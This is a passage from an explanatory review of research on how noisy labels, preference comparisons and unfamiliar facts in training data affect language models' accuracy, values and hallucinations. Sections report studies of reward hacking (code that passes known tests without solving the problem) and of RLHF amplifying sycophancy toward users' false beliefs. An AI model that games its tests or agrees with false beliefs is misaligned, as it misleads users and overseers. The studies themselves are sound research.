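| Reviews | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Reviews | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
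| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong answers did far more damage than typing or grammatical errors, which were about equally harmless. But this comparison confounds the type of error with its location. The typing errors were in the prompts, and the loss in this study covered only the answers, so the models never learned to write those errors. Misspelled answers might well have taught them to misspell.

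In these tests, the models always chose their most likely next word. With 40% random flips, 60% of the labels are still right, so an ideal model would classify reviews almost as well as before. GPT-2 fell about nine points with random flips, to 82.3%. The same number of errors did more harm when the researchers placed them on examples chosen for their influence on the model, which produced the 75.5% in the table. Limited data is a likely reason for the loss under random flips, since a 60–40 split is hard to detect when every review is different. Models can also memorize individual wrong labels. A 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues, cited in the study, found that neural networks learn the correct pattern first and memorize the errors later, so stopping training early can help.

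Llama-2's accuracy rises and falls erratically as the share of wrong labels increases. On reviews, the model did better with 30% wrong labels than with none, and on questions it did much worse with 30% than with 40%. The researchers ran the review test with 40% wrong labels three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, so in the last run the model must often have reversed the labels or failed to produce one. With this much variation between runs, a single score for Llama-2 at a high noise rate means little, and small differences elsewhere in the table may also be chance.

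Training can also change a model internally in ways that don't show up in its test scores. The researchers measured how similarly pairs of models represented the same examples, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. Pairs trained on clean data with different seeds scored at least 0.89. After Qwen2 was trained on reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, its final layer's similarity to that of the clean model was 0.26 for reviews where its prediction had changed and only 0.61 where it had not.

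### How fine-tuning data sets a model's values

Questions of value have no agreed correct answers, so accuracy can't measure how training data affects a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues instead compared the stances in fine-tuning data with the stances of the resulting models. They fine-tuned four pretrained models, Llama-3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), each on two public datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 English examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 examples that another OpenAI model had generated from 175 instruction-answer pairs written by people. The creators of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold particular values.

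At intervals during training, the researchers put their 550 value-laden questions, a set they call V-PRISM, to each model. They calculated two measures for each stance. Drift magnitude is the change in the stance's probability between the start and end of a training stage:

M = v_end − v_start.

Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point.

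On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability that Llama-3-3B would be neutral by 0.38, and the model came close to its peak after only 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.15 and left neutrality almost unchanged (+0.01). The other models and topics showed the same general pattern.

The data had similar leanings. The researchers classified the stances in the examples from each dataset that resembled their test questions. In WildChat 72.3% were neutral, and in Alpaca 67% were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. GPT-3.5 had written nearly all the answers, so much of what the models learned as neutrality on immigration was probably this single demonstrator's systematic tendency to decline to discuss such subjects.

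This fits the averaging argument, since the models moved toward the most common stances in their data. The test is imprecise, though, because WildChat and Alpaca also differ in size, subject matter and style. A stricter experiment would keep the prompts fixed and vary only the proportion of each stance.

### When preference training changes values

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two popular sets of preference comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning with a reward model; direct preference optimization (DPO); and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO that largely stops adjusting the model once it favors the preferred answer by a set margin.

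Most of the shifts were small, but the researchers' claim of "minimal to no value drift" is a little too strong. On UltraFeedback, PPO and DPO raised support for abortion by only 0.05 and 0.07, while SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

According to the researchers, this happens because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Preference training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If both answers politely decline to take a side on kidney sales, the model learns which refusal reads better but almost nothing about kidney sales.

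To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled the supportive answer as preferred throughout one version of the data and the opposing answer as preferred throughout the other. The table shows how much each method raised the probability of the preferred stance in Llama-3-3B after fine-tuning on WildChat.

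| Method | Immigration, support preferred | Immigration, opposition preferred | Abortion, support preferred | Abortion, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 | +0.43 | 0.00 |

Preference training can therefore change a model's values a great deal if the two answers clearly disagree. The researchers attribute the differences between the methods to each method's formula. Weakening PPO's penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model allowed more drift. They say DPO strengthens stances the model already holds and moves it only partway toward others. The abortion results fit this explanation poorly, because DPO moved a mostly neutral model almost all the way to whichever side the preferred answers supported. The training settings may also matter, because DPO's learning rate, which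 controls the size of each update, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO.

PPO may also shift a model's values more than the table suggests. The paper reports that PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 in Llama-3-3B fine-tuned on Alpaca. But it lists exactly the same drift magnitudes for Qwen3-4B as for Llama-3-3B on every topic and with every method, so at least one set of figures is almost certainly a mistake.

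### Flipped labels in preference comparisons

In these experiments every comparison pointed the same way. Real annotators are less consistent, and by 2024 researchers had found that 20% to 40% of the comparisons in common use disagreed with a reference judgment such as an expert's. Some of that was presumably legitimate disagreement, but Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated all of it as noise in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained a small model, T5-Large, with DPO to summarize Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. They treated a much larger reward model's judgments as correct, which let them add errors at any rate they chose. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the fine-tuned model it started from.

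Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training at 45% noise still helped somewhat, with a win rate above one half, but training on completely random comparisons made the model worse.

Im and Li (2025) explain this shape mathematically in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* Their theory covers DPO and several related methods early in training. They treat the model's internal representations of the examples as two clusters, one for each direction of preference, and analyze how often the trained model will rank a new pair wrongly. If the clusters are compact and far apart and there is plenty of data, the error stays near zero up to a threshold in the noise rate ε. As ε approaches one half, the error rises roughly linearly toward one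 half, which is no better than guessing.

The number of comparisons needed to keep the error low grows at least in proportion to

1/(1 − 2ε)².

As with demonstrations, random flips at rate ε multiply the margin between two answers by 1 − 2ε. The data needed to detect that margin grows with the inverse square of this factor, so 20% noise requires about 2.8 times as much data, 40% about 25 times, and 45% about 100 times. A developer with a fixed data budget may therefore notice little harm from moderate noise, then a steep decline as noise rises further.

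Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about how an AI might behave. The model separated the two sides more clearly for willingness to make a certain kind of trade than for desire to remove safety precautions. As the researchers flipped more labels, accuracy stayed high for longer on the first behavior. A version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to follow instructions separated both behaviors better than the base model and was more robust to noise, while a smaller model was worse in both respects. The same error rate could therefore be harmless for one moral question but serious for another whose two sides the model represents as nearly alike.

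Gao and colleagues found that the noise rate mattered much more than the type of noise. They compared random flips, flips that were more common when two answers were close in quality, and flips from an imprecise reward model. But in all three cases, the better answer in each pair was still more likely to win, and the same is true of the noise in Im and Li's theory. Neither study covers a mistake like Ben's, which could lead most annotators to choose the worse answer to the same question. In that case, collecting more comparisons from the same people would only make the model more confident in the wrong ranking.

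## Demonstrators who know less or more than the model

The effect of a demonstration also depends on what the model has already learned. Clara's answer, which overlooked Iran, can teach a better-informed model to leave out facts it has learned. A model can also learn to make things up if it is trained on a transplant surgeon's answer full of figures it has never seen.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

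As models improve, more annotators will be in Clara's position. Ye and colleagues simulated this by using small models as demonstrators for larger ones on three tasks. GSM8K contains school math problems, and BIRD contains questions that a model answers by writing a database query. SaferPaca mixes 9,500 general instructions with 500 safety-related ones, and includes demonstrations that refuse unsafe requests.

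For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on good answers to half of the training questions. The supervisor then answered the other half, and the researchers trained a larger model, the student, on those answers. The four pairings had supervisors of 2 or 7 billion parameters and students of 7 or 70 billion. On new questions, every student did better than its supervisor but fell well short of the same model trained on the original answers.

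Researchers call this effect weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues reported it in 2023 for classification, where a model picks from a fixed list of labels, and Ye and colleagues extended the work to written answers.

The effect is compatible with the averaging argument, which implies that a model is right only as often as its demonstrators, because that argument assumes unlimited data. With a few thousand examples, a student can copy its supervisor's mistakes on new problems only if it can predict which problems the supervisor gets wrong, and how. That may be harder than solving the problems. If so, a student would pick up Ben's misconception more readily than a small model's muddled arithmetic, because the misconception leads to the same conclusion every time.

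### Why preference training left the errors in place

Ye and colleagues tested whether preference comparisons could remove the remaining errors. To simulate unreliable comparisons, they trained another copy of the small model to choose between two answers, then ran several rounds of DPO on its choices. The students improved little or not at all, and some got worse.

The difficulty is choosing β, the setting that controls how strongly DPO penalizes a model for moving away from its fine-tuned starting point. With perfect comparisons, which always favored the correct answer, a low β worked best because the student had to change a lot to unlearn its supervisor's mistakes. With the small model's comparisons, a low β also let the student adapt to that model's errors, which lowered the student's accuracy. A high β prevented this but kept the student close to its starting point, so it retained its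 earlier mistakes. Only a narrow range of β values brought any improvement.

The researchers also tried three variants of DPO that other groups had proposed for noisy comparisons, but these did little better. Some of the theory behind such methods assumes that preference labels are flipped at random, and the errors here were not random. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which might behave differently.

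### Correcting the demonstrations instead

Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations, a method they call iterative label refinement. Each round has six steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two equal halves.
2. Fine-tune a separate model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts in the other half, where it cannot simply repeat a mistake it has memorized.
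4. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the cases where the annotator was most confident.
6. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revised data, so that it does not inherit the previous model's errors.

The annotator does not have to be very accurate. Suppose that among 1,000 pairs, only the new answer is right in 200 and only the old one is right in 100. An annotator who picks the right answer 60% of the time in each group adds 120 correct answers to the data and removes 40.

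The table shows GSM8K accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter student with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor. The cDPO variant was the most accurate of the three after four rounds.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The gain is modest here, but label refinement beat DPO in all four pairings, and on GSM8K it helped the 70-billion-parameter student more.

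When the researchers replaced demonstrations without the annotator's comparisons, performance fell on every task. In the example above, accepting every new answer should still help, since it would add 200 correct answers and remove 100. The researchers suspect model collapse, in which models deteriorate from training on their own unselected output. The new answers may also have been less accurate than in my example, since each model had trained on only half of the data.

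The researchers repeated the experiment with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 general instructions, without looking anything up. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest instead of the machine learning method. Other workers then had up to a minute to compare a worker's answer with a model's, and for more than 20% of the prompts they preferred the model's with at least moderate confidence. Label refinement again improved the model steadily over two rounds, while DPO improved it slowly or leveled off. The workers' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable, though, since the results most resembled the simulations with bad demonstrations and perfect comparisons.

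Label refinement assumes that one of the two answers is better. On the kidney question, an annotator who favors legal sale could replace Emma's answer as easily as Ben's, and the revised data would contain less error and less disagreement.

### Facts that the model does not have

Suppose the surgeon's answer gives the number of kidneys transplanted at her hospital last year, which appeared nowhere in the pretraining data. The model can memorize this number, but that won't help it answer questions about other hospitals. It also learns to state a precise number and never write "I don't know", and this habit does carry over. When asked about another hospital, the model may choose a plausible number and state it just as firmly.

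Leo Gao made this argument in the 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning is another name for training on demonstrations. If a demonstrator's answer y to a prompt x depends on some fact h that the model can't see, the best imitation is

p(y | x) = Σₕ p(y | x, h) · p(h | x).

Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then answering as if the guess were known to be true. Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to act as though it knew only as much as the demonstrator, as with Clara. Leo Gao considered this less dangerous, though it could lead developers to underestimate the model.

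In a talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman similarly described fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on facts the model already stores. If the demonstrations go beyond those facts, the function has to include guessing.

Confident falsehoods have sources besides unfamiliar facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, shows that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none.

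### Fine-tuning on new knowledge

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the pretrained model short factual questions many times, varying the examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four categories:

- *Highly known*: the model's most likely answer was always correct.
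- *Maybe known*: its most likely answer was sometimes correct.
- *Weakly known*: its most likely answer was never correct, but random sampling sometimes produced the correct one.
- *Unknown*: it never gave the correct answer.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference to its test accuracy. After 50 passes, it had learned all the facts, and including the unknown ones lowered its test accuracy. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly after 5 to 10 passes, but only 55.8% after 50.

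Across all the datasets, test accuracy in percent roughly followed

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the number of known facts the model had learned, as a share of the whole training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore did about as much harm as learning a known one did good.

A developer can avoid most of this harm by stopping early or removing unknown facts, but removing too much can also lower accuracy. Training only on "highly known" facts gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for "maybe known" facts. Demonstrations seem most useful near the edge of what the model knows.

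The finding holds in newer models, but researchers dispute its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy did not fall.

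To find the cause of the harm, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by no more than 4. The two should have done equal damage if the harm came from rewarding guesses. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly disturb stored facts about things the model represents similarly. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model toward putting Milan there too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that after learning a new fact, a model becomes more likely to give the same answer in irrelevant contexts.

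The researchers' remedy was self-distillation, which penalizes the model for departing from the predictions of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. With it, accuracy fell by 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On ordinary instruction data from Alpaca, accuracy fell by 1.7 points instead of 7.4.

These experiments do not settle Leo Gao's argument, because they count only errors on questions the model could answer before fine-tuning. The argument also predicts more guessing about things the model never knew.

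### Keeping demonstrations within the model's knowledge

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing that prediction. They broke 3,468 crowd-written demonstrations into claims and tested a pretrained model, Qwen 3 4B, on each factual one. Another model then rewrote the demonstrations without the factual claims that Qwen could not consistently recall, about 21% of them. If too little remained to answer the prompt, it wrote a refusal.

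The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on the original demonstrations and another on the rewritten ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% with the original data to 56% with the rewritten data. But refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half.

The refusals in the rewritten data could alone have caused much of this caution. So in a further test, the researchers used the same prompts in every version of the training data, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in each, and varied only the share of factual claims in the answers that were known.

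| Known claims in training | Refusals, out of 500 biographies | Supported claims in the other biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three versions of the model were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the version whose other demonstrations stayed within the model's knowledge refused often. This is good evidence that training on unfamiliar claims teaches a model to answer when it doesn't know. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the answers in the 0% version also contained fewer claims on average.

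Caution also makes a model less helpful outside factual questions. On an instruction-following test, the model trained on the rewritten demonstrations refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those it refused asked for creative writing.

None of these studies measured values, but answers to moral questions often depend on facts. If Emma supports her view by citing studies of poor donors, and the model has never seen those studies, it may learn to support the same view by citing studies that don't exist.

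### When a weaker model gives better labels

Developers often have a strong model write demonstrations for a smaller one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes a case where this backfired. Africa and Mani trained Llama-3.1-8B to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that passes the known tests without solving the problem. They then fine-tuned the model on its own answers to other prompts, which reduced the reward hacking somewhat.

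Next they replaced some of those answers with answers from an 8- or 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained in reward hacking. The table shows the change in reward hacking, averaged over five methods of producing the model's own answers.

| Answers replaced | From the 8-billion model | From the 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
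| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

Africa and Mani suggest three explanations. The smaller model's answers may be more varied, which could help the student learn something more general, while the larger model's may be so uniform that the student picks up superficial patterns. The larger model's answers may also differ too much from what the student would write. A third possibility is that answers from a model of similar size fit the student's internal representations better.

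The paper has some indirect evidence for a mismatch. Answers differed about ten times as much between 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models on the reward hacking prompts as on prompts that tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Repeating the experiment with sycophancy would be a useful check, because a mismatch should do less harm there.

The figures are probably relative changes. The paper defines them in percentage points, but the model hacked only 22.8% of the time to begin with, so a drop of 39 points is impossible. The two entries in the top row should describe the same condition, yet they differ by 5.4, which gives an idea of the noise. The main text also describes the smaller labeler as an instruction-tuned model, while the appendix describes it as a base model. The trend in both columns seems larger than the noise, but it concerns one student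 and one kind of misbehavior, so it only weakly supports the researchers' advice that a weaker labeler may be preferable when label quality is uncertain.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Annotators also differ from one another in expertise. Developers could weight them by estimated skill, but most only decide whom to hire. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined how much that decision matters, using preference comparisons rather than demonstrations. The data came from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale.

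The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs, so the "expert view" often depends on the rule for resolving their disagreements. Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers favored opposite answers in 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and one group called a tie on the other 14.4%.

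Across all the comparisons, the groups' majority verdicts differed about as often when the two models were closely matched overall (48.1%) as when one was much stronger (51.4%). This does not show that the groups disagreed as often when one answer was clearly better, because a strong and a weak model can still give equally good answers to a particular prompt.

It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from expertise. Suppose that experts and crowdworkers had identical views, and that on every pair 80% of each group preferred the same answer. Two people from one group would agree with each other 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Among the pairs where both groups were unanimous, they would choose opposite winners in

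2 · 0.8² · 0.2² / 0.68² ≈ 11%

of cases, by chance alone. That is more than the 9.2% Jha found. Comparing two separate pairs of experts would show how much disagreement to expect without any gap in expertise, but MultiPref has only two experts per item.

Despite their disagreements, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order. Many of the reversals cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Luck also helped, because switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were only 0.8 to 2.9 points. The fifth was 11.1 points. The closest pair had a 38% chance of trading places. Jha estimates that a change of annotators would alter the order in 28% of six-model rankings, 86% of ten-model rankings and nearly all twenty-model rankings.

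A stable ranking therefore offers little reassurance to a developer who trains on the individual labels. Jha expects reward models to learn the differences between groups, but tested only language models that act as judges. Three open models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Developers who use such judges to select demonstrations may be favoring what crowdworkers prefer. Another possible explanation for the gap is that the experts' majority is harder to match, given how often the two experts disagreed.

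## How training and decoding amplify faults in the data

An ideal imitator repeats each fault as often as its demonstrators do, and the students in Ye and colleagues' experiments made fewer mistakes than their supervisors. But a fault can also become more common between the data and the user. The amplification of a trait is a difference between two rates:

amplification = rate in the model's answers − rate in the training data,

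or, for a single stage of training,

amplification = rate after the stage − rate before it.

A negative result means that the trait has become rarer. The two versions can have opposite signs. Suppose that 30% of demonstrations contain Ben's misconception, that the fine-tuned model repeats it in 20% of its answers, and that reinforcement learning raises this to 25%. Reinforcement learning has amplified the misconception by 5 percentage points, but the finished model still shows it less often than the data did.

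### Choosing the likeliest words

One kind of amplification happens after training is over. A trained model supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, called decoding, picks words from them. Most decoding procedures have a setting called temperature, τ, which turns the model's probabilities p into new ones, q:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer with the probability it learned. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so a 60/40 split among demonstrators becomes 69/31, since 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) is about 0.69. As the temperature approaches zero, the split approaches 100/0, and the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

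Lowering the temperature can help greatly on factual questions. The model trained on one expert and two coin-tossers was right 63% of the time, and at a temperature near zero it would always be right. This is the exception to Zhang and colleagues' rule that a model can't beat its best demonstrator. But a temperature near zero would make the model whose demonstrators shared a misconception always wrong, when before it was right 37% of the time.

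When the split reflects legitimate disagreement, a low temperature suppresses the less common view without removing any error. At a temperature of 0.5, an opinion that 10% of demonstrators hold appears in 1.2% of answers. If a pool of people is divided 60/40 on the kidney question, someone who asks ten of them has a 99% chance of hearing the minority view at least once, but would never hear it by asking the model ten times at a temperature near zero. A model's measured values therefore depend on the decoding settings as well as its training.

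Because decoding works word by word, a model can favor a minority view if the demonstrations supporting it are worded more uniformly than the rest. Suppose that 40% of the demonstrations support kidney sales and all begin with "Yes", while the other 60% oppose them and begin equally often with "No", "Legalizing" and "Markets". "Yes" is the most likely first word, so the model will support kidney sales at a temperature near zero. At 0.5, it will do so 57% of the time. This effect could matter when a developer mixes handwritten demonstrations with more uniform ones from a model.

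Another common procedure, nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely words whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, a 60/40 choice between two words becomes 100/0, but a 59/41 choice stays as it is.

### An early measurement of amplified faults

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) compared people's replies with those of models trained on them. The human replies came from three datasets in which crowdworkers chatted about a topic with a relevant passage to draw on. Two linguists judged about 200 human replies from each dataset and 200 replies from each model. They counted a reply as a hallucination if the passage did not support all of it. The table gives the percentage of replies that were hallucinations.

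| Writer | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Fine-tuned GPT-2 amplified the fault by 15 to 19 points. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the fault also became more severe, as the share of replies with no support at all rose from 19.7% to 66.0%. DoHA, which processes the passage and the conversation separately, seems to have amplified the fault less, but its increase of 6.5 points on Wizard of Wikipedia could be due to chance in samples of this size.

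CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with added signals that steer it toward supported, impersonal replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it cut the rate of unsupported replies by 26 points, but 42.0% of its replies were uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of human replies. It often copied the passage and ignored what the other speaker had said.

The size of the amplification depends on the baseline. Crowdworkers who judged 4,000 of the human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia put the hallucination rate at 74.4%, and by that baseline GPT-2's increase would be only 6.8 points. The linguists' figure is the fairer baseline because they also judged the models' replies. Even so, the human replies they judged came from the training data, while the models' replies came from test conversations. Not every hallucination in this sense is a mistake, since about half of those in Wizard of Wikipedia expressed opinions, feelings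 or personal experiences.

Dziri and colleagues proposed four causes but did not test them:

- During training the models always continued a person's text, but in use they continued their own, so one bad phrase could lead to another.
- The fine-tuning loss forces a model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones.
- The models may have given supported replies the highest probability, only for random sampling to pick something else.
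- Pretraining on internet text may have left its own biases.

The third proposal could also be backwards. The researchers used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6, which favors whatever is common, and unsupported replies were common. Running the same models with several decoding settings would show which explanation is right.

These models are much smaller and less advanced than current assistants, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Recent work on amplification has focused on reinforcement learning.

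### Why rewards spread traits that nobody chose

Sycophancy often increases after training on human preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for this that applies to any trait. For a given prompt, let g(y) be 1 if answer y has the trait and 0 if it does not, and let r(y) be the answer's reward. Let b be the optimization pressure, which is higher when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. Ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight w(y) = e^(b · r(y)), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

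p_new(y) = p_old(y) · w(y) / E[w],

where E is an average over the starting model's answers. The new rate of the trait is E[g · w] / E[w]. Subtracting the old rate, E[g], gives

change = (E[g · w] − E[g] · E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(g, w) / E[w].

When answers with the trait have a higher average weight than the rest, the covariance is positive and the trait becomes more common, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

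Suppose that 30 of every 100 answers agree with a user's false belief and that each has twice the weight of each of the other 70. The total weight is 60 + 70 = 130, so agreement rises to 60/130, or 46%, and the odds of agreement double. If the pressure doubles and all the answers in each group have the same reward, the ratio of weights becomes four and agreement reaches 63%. If agreeing answers instead have half the weight of the others, agreement falls to 18%.

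Under weak pressure, whether agreement becomes more or less common depends only on which group has the higher average reward, but under strong pressure a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. Suppose that nine in ten of the agreeing answers get a reward of 0, the tenth is charming enough to get 3, and every correction gets 1. At b = 0.5, agreement falls from 30% to 26% because corrections have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3. At b = 2, agreement rises to 71% because the charming answers outweigh the corrections.

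### How annotators teach a model to agree

A reward model can learn from its annotators to favor answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. They compute the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, then average over the pairs. If the reward model can fit the annotators' choices exactly, it gives agreeing answers a higher average reward than correcting ones precisely when this average is positive.

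A reward model can score correction above agreement even when annotators usually choose the agreeing answer in most pairs. If they choose it 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds of choosing it are −0.11, so the model scores correction higher.

This bias leads the model to agree with the user, whether the user supports or opposes kidney sales. Balancing the topics or the users' opinions in the data would therefore not remove it, and averaging the model's stances over both kinds of user might not reveal it. The researchers conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the misconception the prompt expresses.

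To find out how often rewards favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average score.

They then tested whether this difference predicted behavior under best-of-N sampling, in which a developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where rewards favored agreement and fell on the others. Part of this result follows from the method, because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to select the answers. But they sorted the prompts using a different model's answers, so the difference was not specific to one model's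 writing.

A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its fine-tuned counterpart, although rewards favored agreement on only a minority of prompts. This is consistent with the covariance result, because large reward differences in favor of agreement on a few prompts can outweigh small differences against it on many.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop sycophancy from increasing. It subtracts

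(1/b) · log(m₁/m₀)

from the reward of each agreeing answer, where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. In the example with a ratio of two, this halves the weight of agreement and leaves its rate at 30%. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the researchers did not test it in training.

### Following a trait through training

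The covariance result compares the start of ideal training with its end. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the same idea to each step of actual training. If ω(y) is an answer's probability after a step divided by its probability before, the trait's rate changes by Cov(ω, g). This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The equation accounts for a change that has already happened but doesn't predict the next one.

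The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method that generates several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct.

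The researchers then tested whether changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. Suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time in training had almost no influence by the end. But in one of three runs at 50%, and two of three at each of 75% and 90%, the model followed nearly every wrong suggestion. The covariances summed over training matched the measured change to within 0.016 on average in each condition.

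Soubki and colleagues compare sycophancy to an animal trait that spreads because it happens to accompany a useful one. The analogy is loose here, because copying a suggestion that is right 75% of the time itself earns rewards. Although the reward was correct, the training questions reinforced a bad habit. Runs under the same conditions also produced different habits, so a developer who checked only one run could miss the problem.

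Demonstrations influence this process by setting how common a trait is at the start. In its report on Beam, Reflection AI gives a formula for how much a behavior's log-weight grows with each batch of GRPO training:

growth = c · π · A,

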